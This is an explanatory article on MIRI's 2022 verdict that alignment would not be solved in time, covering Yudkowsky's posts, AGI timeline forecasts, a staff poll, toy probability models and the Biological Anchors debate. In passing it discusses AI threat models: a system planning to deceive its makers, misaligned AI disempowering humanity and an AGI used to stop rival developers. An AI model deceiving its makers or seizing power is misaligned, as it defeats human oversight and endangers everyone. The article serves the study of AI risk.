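# The short AI timelines and forecasting bets behind MIRI's 2022 verdict on alignment

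## What MIRI declared in 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans. For most of its history it worked on alignment, the problem of making such systems pursue what their makers intend. The problem becomes urgent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways but which broadly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. In 2022 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment before dangerous AI arrived. His verdict depended on both how hard he thought alignment was and how little time he thought was left. Around the same time, Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him recorded forecasts and bets about the pace of AI. The best known is his bet with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano over whether an AI would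 win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in existential risk and in better reasoning. From 2013 it worked on "agent foundations", the theory of what it means for a system to reason and act in the world. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, much of which it kept private.

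### From "largely failed" to "incredibly grim"

In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". That research sought practical foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections. By this he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory, and he still had some hope in the theory. MIRI's public mathematical work continued.

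Soares wrote that part of the reason for losing hope was a sense of moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment looked. Slow progress might otherwise have been a reason to keep going, but the field was "working under a deadline", so sufficiently slow work was worth abandoning for something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems.

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat from a group of invited, anonymous participants. He and Rob Bensinger published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When a participant asked how he would reassign the researchers present if he could dictate their work, Yudkowsky said he did not know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the remaining option was to prepare for a "miracle",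 meaning some way in which his picture of the world would turn out to be wrong in humanity's favour.

Another participant asked whether the problem was mainly technical or mainly social. Yudkowsky answered that it was technical, and his explanation in the transcript on MIRI's site depends on a second timeline, the length of the first AGI developer's lead. In his scenario, a careful company builds AGI first. Competitors develop or steal their own between three months and two years later, and sooner or later one of them is careless. To prevent that, the first company would need an AGI powerful enough to stop all the others and aligned well enough to be trusted with the job, and Yudkowsky thought that aligning such a system would take longer than the lead lasts. He imagined DeepMind getting there first, another laboratory within a year, and then Facebook AI Research, hobbyists and intelligence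 agencies. He also described the years remaining before AGI as a common resource, which researchers use up whenever they publish results that help others to build it.

### The April post

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He opened by calling it obvious that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He again argued that alignment research was moving too slowly. He wrote that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He expected Chris Olah's research into how neural networks work internally, at current rates of progress, to yield at best a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its makers, and the managers who received it would have no known way to fix the problem.

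Because survival looked out of reach, Yudkowsky proposed that people work for "dignity" instead, which he measured in humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one unit of dignity, even if the chance remains tiny. He still advised people to reduce the risk. He intended the new measure to keep them motivated and to stop them from adopting comfortable assumptions just because the uncomfortable ones left no hope.

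Only two parts of the post were April Fools' jokes, according to a later comment from inside MIRI, whose author noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had both read and endorsed the comment. The first was the title, because a high probability of doom is not a strategy and MIRI had not adopted one by that name. The second was the answer to the post's last question, in which an imagined reader asks whether it is all a joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then tells the reader to decide by figuring out what is true. The commenter described the rest as Yudkowsky's honest opinion in his usual colloquial style, in which a "0%" chance did not literally mean zero.

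Bensinger very likely wrote the comment. It refers to Yudkowsky in the third person and describes the September chat, which Bensinger and Yudkowsky published, as something "we posted".

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply by the LessWrong user landfish, objected to the slogan as demoralising but also took most of the post's content to be serious, because Yudkowsky had said basically all of it on other days of the year. For example, the phrase about trying to die with more dignity appears in the September 2021 chat, seven months before the post.

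According to the comment, a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low, but the research staff as a whole did not agree that it was below 5%. When the comment's author surveyed the research staff a year earlier, five replied, giving probabilities of failure of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The comment acknowledged that this sample was small and possibly skewed, but three of the five gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance. The 2022 verdict was therefore mainly that of Yudkowsky and Soares. The comment also flatly denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk.

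### Time needed and time available

The full argument followed on 5 June 2022, when Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which has forty-three points. He set a low bar for success and did not ask for a proof of safety or an AI with perfect values. He would have accepted a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would count alignment as solved if anybody survived.

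He also did not think the problem was impossible in principle. He guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. He claimed that humanity was not on course to solve the problem "in practice in time on the first critical try". He thought time was limited because the technology would spread. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, he wrote, five others will be able to, and an agreement among the leaders to hold back only postpones the limit unless progress in hardware and software halts everywhere. He thought the field was making no real progress and had no plan, and that an extra billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

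Let A be the time that alignment research still needs, T the time until somebody can build AGI, and L the lead of the first careful builder over the first careless one. The verdict, in symbols that Yudkowsky did not use, is that A is almost certainly greater than T + L. The inequality omits his argument that the first attempt at a dangerous level of intelligence has to succeed, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. He thought that a time limit with unlimited retries would be a terrifying challenge, and so would a single try with unlimited time, so longer timelines would help but would not remove the difficulty.

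By January 2024 MIRI had adopted the comparison as an institution. It now considered it very unlikely that the alignment field would "make progress quickly enough" to prevent human extinction. Its main stated reason was that understanding of how to align smarter-than-human systems was vastly below what the task was likely to require, and that most existing work either missed the core difficulties or assumed them away. It also expected such systems "soon", meaning that AGI could plausibly be only a few years away and was no longer likely to take thirty years or more, though individual researchers' dates differed by decades. To some staff who already had short timelines, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made it seem more plausible that AGI would need few or no further algorithmic advances.

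MIRI's new strategy followed from the comparison. To lengthen the time available, its first objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until understanding had drastically improved. It kept a research programme, but with less hope that technical work would succeed unless policy gave the field more time. Soares and Yudkowsky went further, holding that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. If alignment needs that much time, moving the arrival of AGI by ten years in either direction hardly changes the verdict.

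A is also the hardest quantity to estimate, and a reader disputed it in a comment under the 2024 update. The commenter argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence of doom. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they could not give up the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein resolved the problem quickly. The commenter thought a solution to alignment was possible within ten years, perhaps much sooner. Conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive at a steady rate, so it is fair to warn against extrapolating from slow progress in the past. But the argument shows only that a breakthrough could come, which Yudkowsky had already allowed for with his "miracle". The estimate of A also mattered to MIRI's politics. Someone replying from the MIRI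 side of the same discussion said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not believe that nobody would solve alignment in time.

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability bears on T, and a forecast of how suddenly it will get there may bear on L. No forecast of AI capabilities measures A, so a forecaster can be right about both the timing and the suddenness and still be wrong about whether alignment is out of reach.

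### How a forecast is scored

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some stated substitute for it, arrives. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. The median alone is an incomplete summary, because two people with the same median can disagree a good deal about how likely arrival is in the next five years.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about when a crew will first land on Mars. Ana gives a landing a 20% chance by the end of 2035 and a 50% chance by the end of 2045, so her median date is 2045. Ben gives it 5% by the end of 2035 and 50% by the end of 2060, so his median is 2060. When 2035 ends, somebody has to resolve the question by deciding whether a landing happened under the stated terms. Good terms cover awkward cases in advance, such as a crew that reaches the surface but dies on impact. Awkward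 cases are most of the problem with AGI, so when MIRI's researchers polled themselves in 2023, they borrowed a definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Once the question has resolved, the score compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what actually happened:

bits of credit to Ana over Ben = log₂ (Ana's probability ÷ Ben's probability)

One bit is a factor of two. If astronauts land by the end of 2035, Ana gains log₂ (0.20 ÷ 0.05) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A judge who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster should now favour her by four to one. If nobody lands, the relevant probabilities are 80% and 95%, and Ben gains log₂ (0.95 ÷ 0.80), about a quarter of a bit, which moves the same judge from even odds to roughly 1.2 to 1. Bits add up over successive questions, provided that each new forecast takes the earlier results into account,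 so Ben would need about eight such quiet outcomes to make up for one landing. (Yudkowsky's units of dignity are bits as well, counted on the odds of survival.)

Disputes about early arrival are typically lopsided in this way. When one side thought an event improbable and the other thought it very improbable, the score changes a lot if the event happens and only slightly if it doesn't. A forecaster whose median date passes without an arrival also loses little, at most one bit, and loses the full bit only to someone who was certain that nothing would happen by then.

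## The dates MIRI's researchers expected, and how far the verdict rested on them

MIRI does not appear to have published a median date for AGI in 2022, the year of the verdict. The evidence for its researchers' views on T, the time left until somebody can build AGI, is a 2017 strategy post, remarks by Soares and Yudkowsky in 2021, a staff poll from late 2023 and a few comments Yudkowsky made after ChatGPT came out. Most of these statements do not define AGI. Several of Yudkowsky's are about when everybody will die, which he expects to happen soon after AGI arrives.

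### Before the verdict

MIRI's researchers had no consensus on timelines in April 2017, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*. Their aggregated estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on nobody having developed AGI by, for instance, 2035. On average, though, they gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI attached no figures to these phrases, didn't define AGI, and seems never to have published the individual estimates. The wording suggests a median around 2035 or later, but it is too vague to score as a forecast.

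MIRI moved its dates earlier for several reasons. AI research was attracting more money and excitement, which would probably attract more talent. AGI had become the stated goal of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory, and groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profit. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, also impressed MIRI. In a few months it went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, without any large conceptual advance. Existing techniques, given plenty of computing power, had met surprisingly few obstacles in a game that depends heavily on pattern recognition, so MIRI lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival humans in other domains.

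Because the new dates put AGI closer, MIRI expected fewer important developers to enter the field before it arrived, and put more weight on its relations with existing ones. An earlier AGI was also more likely to resemble the machine learning of the day, which changed what research was worth doing. MIRI kept its new exploratory work private until at least late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up AGI development and leaving less time for alignment.

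Soares, who was responsible for the ideas in that post, gave explicit numbers four years later in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021). The report by Joe Carlsmith, a senior research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, was about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. It concerned AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks conferring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a reasonably accurate grasp of what power would get them. Soares gave about an 85% chance that such systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070. He warned that he was using a broader concept of his own, roughly AI that can reason long and deeply enough to invent things like lethal nanomachines.

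Soares gave no median date for AGI. He knew of no project on the brink of it, but would not have been especially shocked to hear of one. He thought the news might not come for ten or twenty years, "but it could also be 2". Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, people had called AGI distant because computers could not recognise images, play Go or do simple programming. Almost all of those obstacles had since been overcome, and he said that people pressed to name the next ones could offer only intangibles. He also thought it plausible that AI had come further since 1970 than it still had to go.

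Carlsmith was sympathetic but had doubts. Neuroscience has also made impressive progress for fifty years, and he thought it plausible that researchers were still less than halfway to emulating a human brain. He wasn't sure anybody understood AGI well enough to recognise a technical hurdle. If nobody did, the lack of named hurdles was weak evidence that none existed. Five years would not have shocked him much, but two was "pushing it". Soares conceded he had exaggerated slightly, because he expected some kinds of theorem proving to arrive only just before the end. He summed up his attitude to timelines as "wanna bet?", and Carlsmith was open to betting but wanted to work out his own view first.

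Yudkowsky was much more reluctant to give numbers. In December 2021 he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an attack on *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's report, which gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. In it he called naming particular years cognitively harmful, and he feared that any probabilities he stated would be stupider than his intuitions. He also found AGI timelines bad for his mental health and worried that other people had weaker defences than he did. He acknowledged only that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution whose median "seems to fall well before 2050".

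His more general reason for distrusting dates was that people almost never time a new technology correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903, and two years beforehand others were still saying they were fifty years away. He also offered a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, people could not use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum, but they would know that the danger was growing.

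Yudkowsky could hold this view and still announce in 2022 that time was too short, because he only had to think that alignment would take much longer than the time left before any plausible date for AGI. But his forecast is hard to score. "Well before 2050" could mean 2030 or 2040, and readers have since taken it both ways.

### After ChatGPT

On 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky guessed on Twitter that AGI would not come just from scaling it up, and that the rest would take "surprisingly long from here". He then wrote that parents conceiving that day might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would start kindergarten in about the autumn of 2028, so he was counting less than six years as surprisingly long. He did not define "fair". If he meant roughly even odds, he was giving AI about a 50% chance of killing everybody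 before then, but if he meant 80%, he was giving it only 20%, and his median date could have been much later.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a TIME magazine article from March 2023, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. In it, Yudkowsky described people in the field grieving when a daughter loses her first tooth, because they think she won't get the chance to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so a girl who lost hers that spring would turn eighteen around 2035. As a forecast, this is even vaguer than the kindergarten remark, because he gave no year or probability.

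That autumn, MIRI ran its one numerical poll, asking most of its researchers when they expected AGI as defined in a Metaculus question. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Counted from late 2023, the median falls in 2032, the mean in 2038 and the outlier around 2075.

MIRI did not report how many people answered. If ten did, removing the outlier would lower the mean to about 10.4 years, so one person may account for most of the gap between the mean and the median. The poll also seems to have collected a single number from each researcher, so the median of nine years is the middle answer. It doesn't imply that the group gave AGI a 50% chance by 2032, and the results don't show how likely the staff thought AGI was by, say, 2026.

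The nine-year median also can't be assumed to hold for 2022. The researchers answered after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. A poll in the spring of 2022 might well have produced a later median. Between 2017 and this poll, the median view at MIRI had probably moved from after 2035 to before it, although the two groups of researchers may not have been the same people.

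A tweet by Yudkowsky from about December 2023 prompted the LessWrong discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024*. He asked when the last human who would ever become employable at intellectual work was born, and suggested 2016 or 2020. Children born in those years turn eighteen in 2034 and 2038, so he was placing the end of human intellectual employment in the mid-to-late 2030s or a little after. That could easily come some years after AGI.

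In February 2024 he told the Guardian that, if forced to put probabilities on things, he sensed that the remaining timeline "looks more like five years than 50 years", though it could be two or ten. HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) reprinted the remark under a much firmer headline. Taken literally, he was saying only that five years was a better guess than 50, with a range from 2026 to 2034.

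One LessWrong commenter combined the remarks about kindergarten and the lost tooth with Yudkowsky's bets on the prediction site Manifold, where he had put up to 40% on AI wiping out humanity by 2030. The commenter arrived at a median of 2029, with a very wide margin, and asked whether Yudkowsky would want this called his doctrine. A 40% chance of extinction by 2030 puts the median for extinction after 2030, so the 2029 figure works only as a date for AGI, and only if AGI comes some time before extinction. Another commenter used the 2021 essay alone and read it as implying 2045 at the latest and more likely about 2040. That is eleven years later than the first estimate, and nothing Yudkowsky said in 2021 or 2022 shows which is closer to his view.

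### How long alignment seemed to need

Yudkowsky's estimate of A, the time that alignment research still needs, was in some ways clearer than his estimate of T. AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals to the systems of 2023, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he wrote that solving the safety of superhuman intelligence "could very reasonably take at least half that long". On this estimate, the work would finish in about 2053 or later. That autumn, the median researcher at MIRI expected AGI in nine years. Even if T were three times that, or twenty-seven years, AGI would arrive before the alignment work was finished.

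MIRI was far more hopeful in 2017. It planned to write about why alignment was hard enough that it might require a major research investment over several years, and added in brackets that such an investment might be "not too far off from sufficient". By 2024, somebody replying from MIRI's side of the discussion under the strategy update described the view as "we're very likely generations away from solving alignment". Over the same period, the dates its researchers expected moved from around or beyond 2035 to about 2032. As far as such vague wording allows a comparison, opinion about the difficulty of alignment changed much more. One likely cause is the research programme that MIRI began in 2017, which Soares judged in 2020 to have largely failed.

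The policy Yudkowsky asked for in 2023 fits this reading. He wanted a moratorium with no end date, and dismissed the six-month pause that an open letter had just proposed as far too short to close the gap. If the main problem had been that AGI was arriving ten years too early, he would naturally have asked for a ten-year delay. A reader who saw excerpts from the article asked whether he really thought a thirty-year delay was necessary. The reader argued that such a delay was impossible, so the position amounted to saying that everybody was doomed regardless.

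### What more time would have changed

A toy calculation helps to separate the influence of dates from the influence of difficulty. Suppose that researchers have the same chance, p, of solving alignment in every year until AGI arrives. The chance that they succeed within T years is then

1 − (1 − p)^T

The values of p below are illustrative, and nobody at MIRI proposed them. Nine years is the median answer in the 2023 poll, and 52 years is the outlier's answer. Thirty years is roughly the wait for someone who expected AGI in the early 2050s.

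| Yearly chance of a solution | Solved within 9 years | Within 30 years | Within 52 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 96% | over 99% |
| 2% | 17% | 45% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

Short timelines alone do not produce the verdict. If the chance of solving alignment is 2% a year, the chance of success within nine years is 17%, which is poor but far from Yudkowsky's claim that humanity was not going to solve the problem. The nine-year chance falls below 1% only if the yearly chance is below about 0.11%, and at that rate thirty years would still give only about a 3% chance. So somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky was in 2022 must have thought a solution very unlikely in any given year, and moving AGI from the early 2030s to the early 2050s would make little difference to that person's verdict.

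Dates would have mattered much more to some of his colleagues. Three of the five researchers who answered the internal survey described earlier put the probability of failure at about 70%. If this were entirely the risk of failing to solve alignment within nine years, having thirty years with the same yearly chance of solving it would lower the risk to about 30%. For the colleague who answered 98%, the same extension would lower it only to about 93%. The survey asked about more than technical failure, and its respondents may not have expected AGI in nine years, so these numbers are an illustration rather than anyone's actual view. But they suggest that short timelines could have been central to one researcher's pessimism and almost irrelevant to another's.

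Soares was somewhere in between in 2021. Besides the 85% for powerful AI by 2070, he gave a 95% chance that, if powerful AI was feasible, aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would want to deploy anyway. He gave another 95% chance that the misaligned systems would then disempower humanity. Multiplying the three gives the 77% chance of catastrophe that Soares reported, against about 5% for Carlsmith. Soares thought his own figure was probably a bit low. Of the 23% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070, 15 percentage points come from the possibility that powerful AI isn't feasible by then. Soares likewise wrote that most of the hope in his estimate came from having more time than he expected.

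If the 85% had been 50%, the same multiplication would have given 45% instead of 77%, so his probability of catastrophe by 2070 was quite sensitive to dates. His probability of catastrophe once powerful AI became feasible was about 90%, regardless of the 85%. Even this figure seems to have depended partly on timing, because when Carlsmith asked about AGI arriving after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

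Soares also described the difficulty differently from Yudkowsky. He expected alignment to be too hard to complete between one team having a sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying a dangerous one, but he did not expect it to be "a feat of herculean difficulty" beyond anything humanity had faced before. This period is close to L, the lead of the first careful builder. He thought its exact length mattered less than how prepared people were when it began, and three years instead of three months would not have reassured him much. Extra years before AGI would have helped by allowing more preparation, but the work had been going badly, so he did not expect it to be finished by then.

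By January 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky both wanted to leave alignment to cognitively enhanced humans. In the toy model, this is close to saying that p is negligible for people as they are now. The two may still have differed. In the discussion under MIRI's update, someone replying from MIRI's side pointed out that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky as far as the respondent knew, had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult. Soares might therefore be less surprised by a breakthrough, and some others at MIRI were much more optimistic than Soares.

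### Whether the yearly chance could rise

The toy model's least realistic feature may be that it holds p constant. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on p rising once enhanced people start work. If p is 0.2% for twenty-five years and then 2% for the next twenty-five, the chance of success over the fifty years is about 43%, compared with about 10% if p stays at 0.2%. A very long delay would therefore matter a lot even to someone who thinks today's researchers have almost no hope.

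A delay of about ten years would not help much in this way. One reader of the 2024 update thought embryo selection would take decades or generations to have a useful effect, while others thought gene editing was feasible within the next few decades. Either way, a child selected as an embryo at the time of MIRI's poll would be about eight years old at the poll's median date for AGI.

Carlsmith expected p to rise for a different reason. He thought AI systems would become dangerous gradually, giving researchers years to work with systems capable enough to provide real evidence about the problem, and weaker AI systems to help them. If he is right, the years just before AGI matter much more to alignment than earlier years, and slow progress in 2021 is a poor guide to how much researchers will achieve by the time AGI arrives. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* used a similar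 argument against the moratorium, saying that people who could not build large systems for thirty years would learn almost nothing about how such systems fail. Someone else replied that governments could use the time to work out regulation and monitoring, which a purely technical estimate of A leaves out.

Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try applies here too, so much of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Carlsmith thought these lessons would accumulate usefully, while Yudkowsky thought they would not be enough. Changing the date of AGI does not resolve this, although a slower approach to AGI would give the lessons more time to accumulate.

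### A breakthrough within ten years

The reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 update that a solution was possible within ten years was in effect disputing p itself. This reader cited Newton and Darwin as well as Einstein, and argued that conceptual progress often looks from the outside like somebody doing something odd in a corner, until the work suddenly makes sense to everyone else.

The toy calculation is compatible with sudden progress, because a problem with a constant yearly chance of being solved can show no visible progress for years until somebody solves it. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's belief that people with the right textbook could build an aligned superintelligence in six months, which implies that most of the difficulty is in finding the ideas. The reader was challenging his confidence that nobody will find them. If "possible within ten years" means a 20% chance, p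 is about 2.2%, which is ten times too high for failure to be near-certain. The reader also thought that p was partly a matter of choice, and that it would rise if more people developed their own approaches from different starting assumptions. On this view, MIRI's move towards policy work risked making the failure it predicted slightly more likely.

MIRI's records from before the verdict give some support to the claim that progress is hard to foresee. MIRI graded its yearly progress in five research areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and listed the grades for 2015 and 2016 beside the ones it had predicted. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. The biggest miss was in 2016, when MIRI predicted limited progress on how an agent can reason reliably about agents smarter than itself, but later graded its progress a 4. MIRI was grading its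 own work on subproblems, and a good year on one of them may not have brought a solution to alignment any closer. But if MIRI's researchers could be three points out on a five-point scale over a single year, it is hard to see how anybody could be confident about the next thirty years.

Another critic, commenting on the 2024 update, had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011. The critic recalled that MIRI was then overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI capabilities and alignment, and thought it was now probably overconfident in the opposite direction. MIRI could reply that it changed its mind for good reason, because it had tried two research programmes and seen how little they achieved relative to what was needed. That justifies lowering p, but it is much weaker support for putting p at 0.1%. Even if p were 2%, a few dozen people would fail to find a solution in ten years about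 82% of the time.

The critic gave roughly a 50% chance of doom from a failure of alignment and a 50% chance of doom even if alignment succeeded, or about 75% overall. Doom here included losing most of the future's value as well as extinction. The critic considered this risk more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development.

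## Yudkowsky against the 2050s forecast of Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate T instead of guessing it. Her draft report, *Biological Anchors*, estimated when an AI project could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It gave a 10% chance by about 2031 and a 50% chance by about 2052. If so, alignment researchers probably had about thirty years left. Open Philanthropy, which controlled much of the money in AI safety, took the forecast seriously. Yudkowsky thought the method could not work and, separately, that the forecast dates were too late.

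### How the model arrives at 2052

Cotra first estimated how much computation, or "compute", training a transformative model would take using the methods of 2020. She then projected how much compute the best-funded project could afford in each later year. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, took about 10^23 FLOPs.

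For the first estimate, she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to "train" one. The training could mean one person's childhood or all of evolution, so she used six answers, or anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. The medians below come from a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The weights come from the blogger Scott Alexander's explainer, *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022).

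| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
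| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, instead of 20% and 15%. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

The three brain-sized networks receive 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra started from another report by Carlsmith, who thought the brain probably performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. She took roughly the middle of that range and multiplied it by ten, because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. At about ten FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside a neural network), this implies 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3 had. She then used scaling laws measured on existing networks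 to estimate how much training data a network that large would need.

The Biological Anchors forecast depends on the "horizon", which is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change in the network's behaviour was an improvement. A slot machine player finds out in a second, but someone starting a company may need ten years. Cotra considered the right horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

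Three trends determine what training run a project can afford. Cotra assumed that the compute required would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Suppose a transformative model needs 10^33 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so training the model then would have cost about $10 quadrillion. If the price of compute and the amount required both halve every 2.5 years, each has halved eight times by 2040, and the cost has fallen to about $150 billion. By then, spending has doubled seven and a half times from its 2025 level, to about $180 billion, so the model becomes affordable in about 2040. Cotra did a more careful version of this calculation for every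 anchor, with wide error bars, and took a weighted average of the results. She got about an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

In this simplified version, multiplying the requirement by ten delays the date by only about two and a half years, or about four years once spending reaches its limit. A tenfold error in an anchor therefore affects the forecast much less than an error in how fast the trends grow, which compounds every year.

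### The comparison with brains

Yudkowsky wrote his reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, as a dialogue, including Open Philanthropy's side. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. He thought biology was almost no help with the third, because an AI will use computation so differently from a brain.

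Yudkowsky drew an analogy with energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, since everybody knows that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently, and that people accept a comparison based on computation only because they don't know how a brain uses it or how a future AGI would. "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock", he wrote. In his view, averaging several estimates or putting wide error bars around them didn't help if all of them measured the wrong thing.

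Yudkowsky also cited a precedent from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's processing power, ten trillion operations per second, by then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. Yudkowsky responded that Cotra could not know what the next change in AI would be, any more than Moravec could have known in 1988 that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs.

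Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the comparison on its behalf in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved steadily as it used more power, had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and was starting to manage vision and speech within a few orders of magnitude of a human's. He saw roughly this pattern with computation. This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison is arbitrary, but it supports only the claim that more compute brings more ability. Cotra also needed to know how much compute would be enough.

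### A new method

Yudkowsky's second objection was that somebody would find a cheaper way to build AGI before anybody could afford Cotra's. She had allowed for better algorithms, but as a steady yearly fall in the cost of using 2020 methods. He expected AGI developers to take "an algorithmically different approach", at least if AGI came as late as 2040. He allowed that if it came in 2025, some researchers might already know which approach would work.

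Yudkowsky applied a yearly discount to the past to show that it misdescribes progress in AI. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, researchers using only techniques from before 2017 should match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice its compute. Techniques from 2006 should be enough to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky thought both implausible. In 2006 researchers could barely train networks with many layers, and extra compute didn't help much. The winners of a 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because nobody then had a standard way to turn more compute into a better single model.

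Alexander collected several replies to this argument. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more compute improves it, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, pointed out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He thought compute explained more of the progress, partly because researchers with more compute can try more ideas. If Xu and Shulman are right, new methods matter but tend to appear soon after there is enough compute to use them, so a forecaster can still get a reasonable date by projecting compute.

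Christiano offered figures from computer chess that support both sides. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 world championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. With modern hardware, it could have spent less than a thousandth as much on compute. Hardware therefore looks much more important for matching the 1995 champion, but software looks more important for matching the best programs of 2015, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old algorithms to that level.

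Yudkowsky mostly suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized network and trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT architecture probably could become transformative, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. He also found it odd to be confident that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier paradigms had changed more often because they were achieving less.

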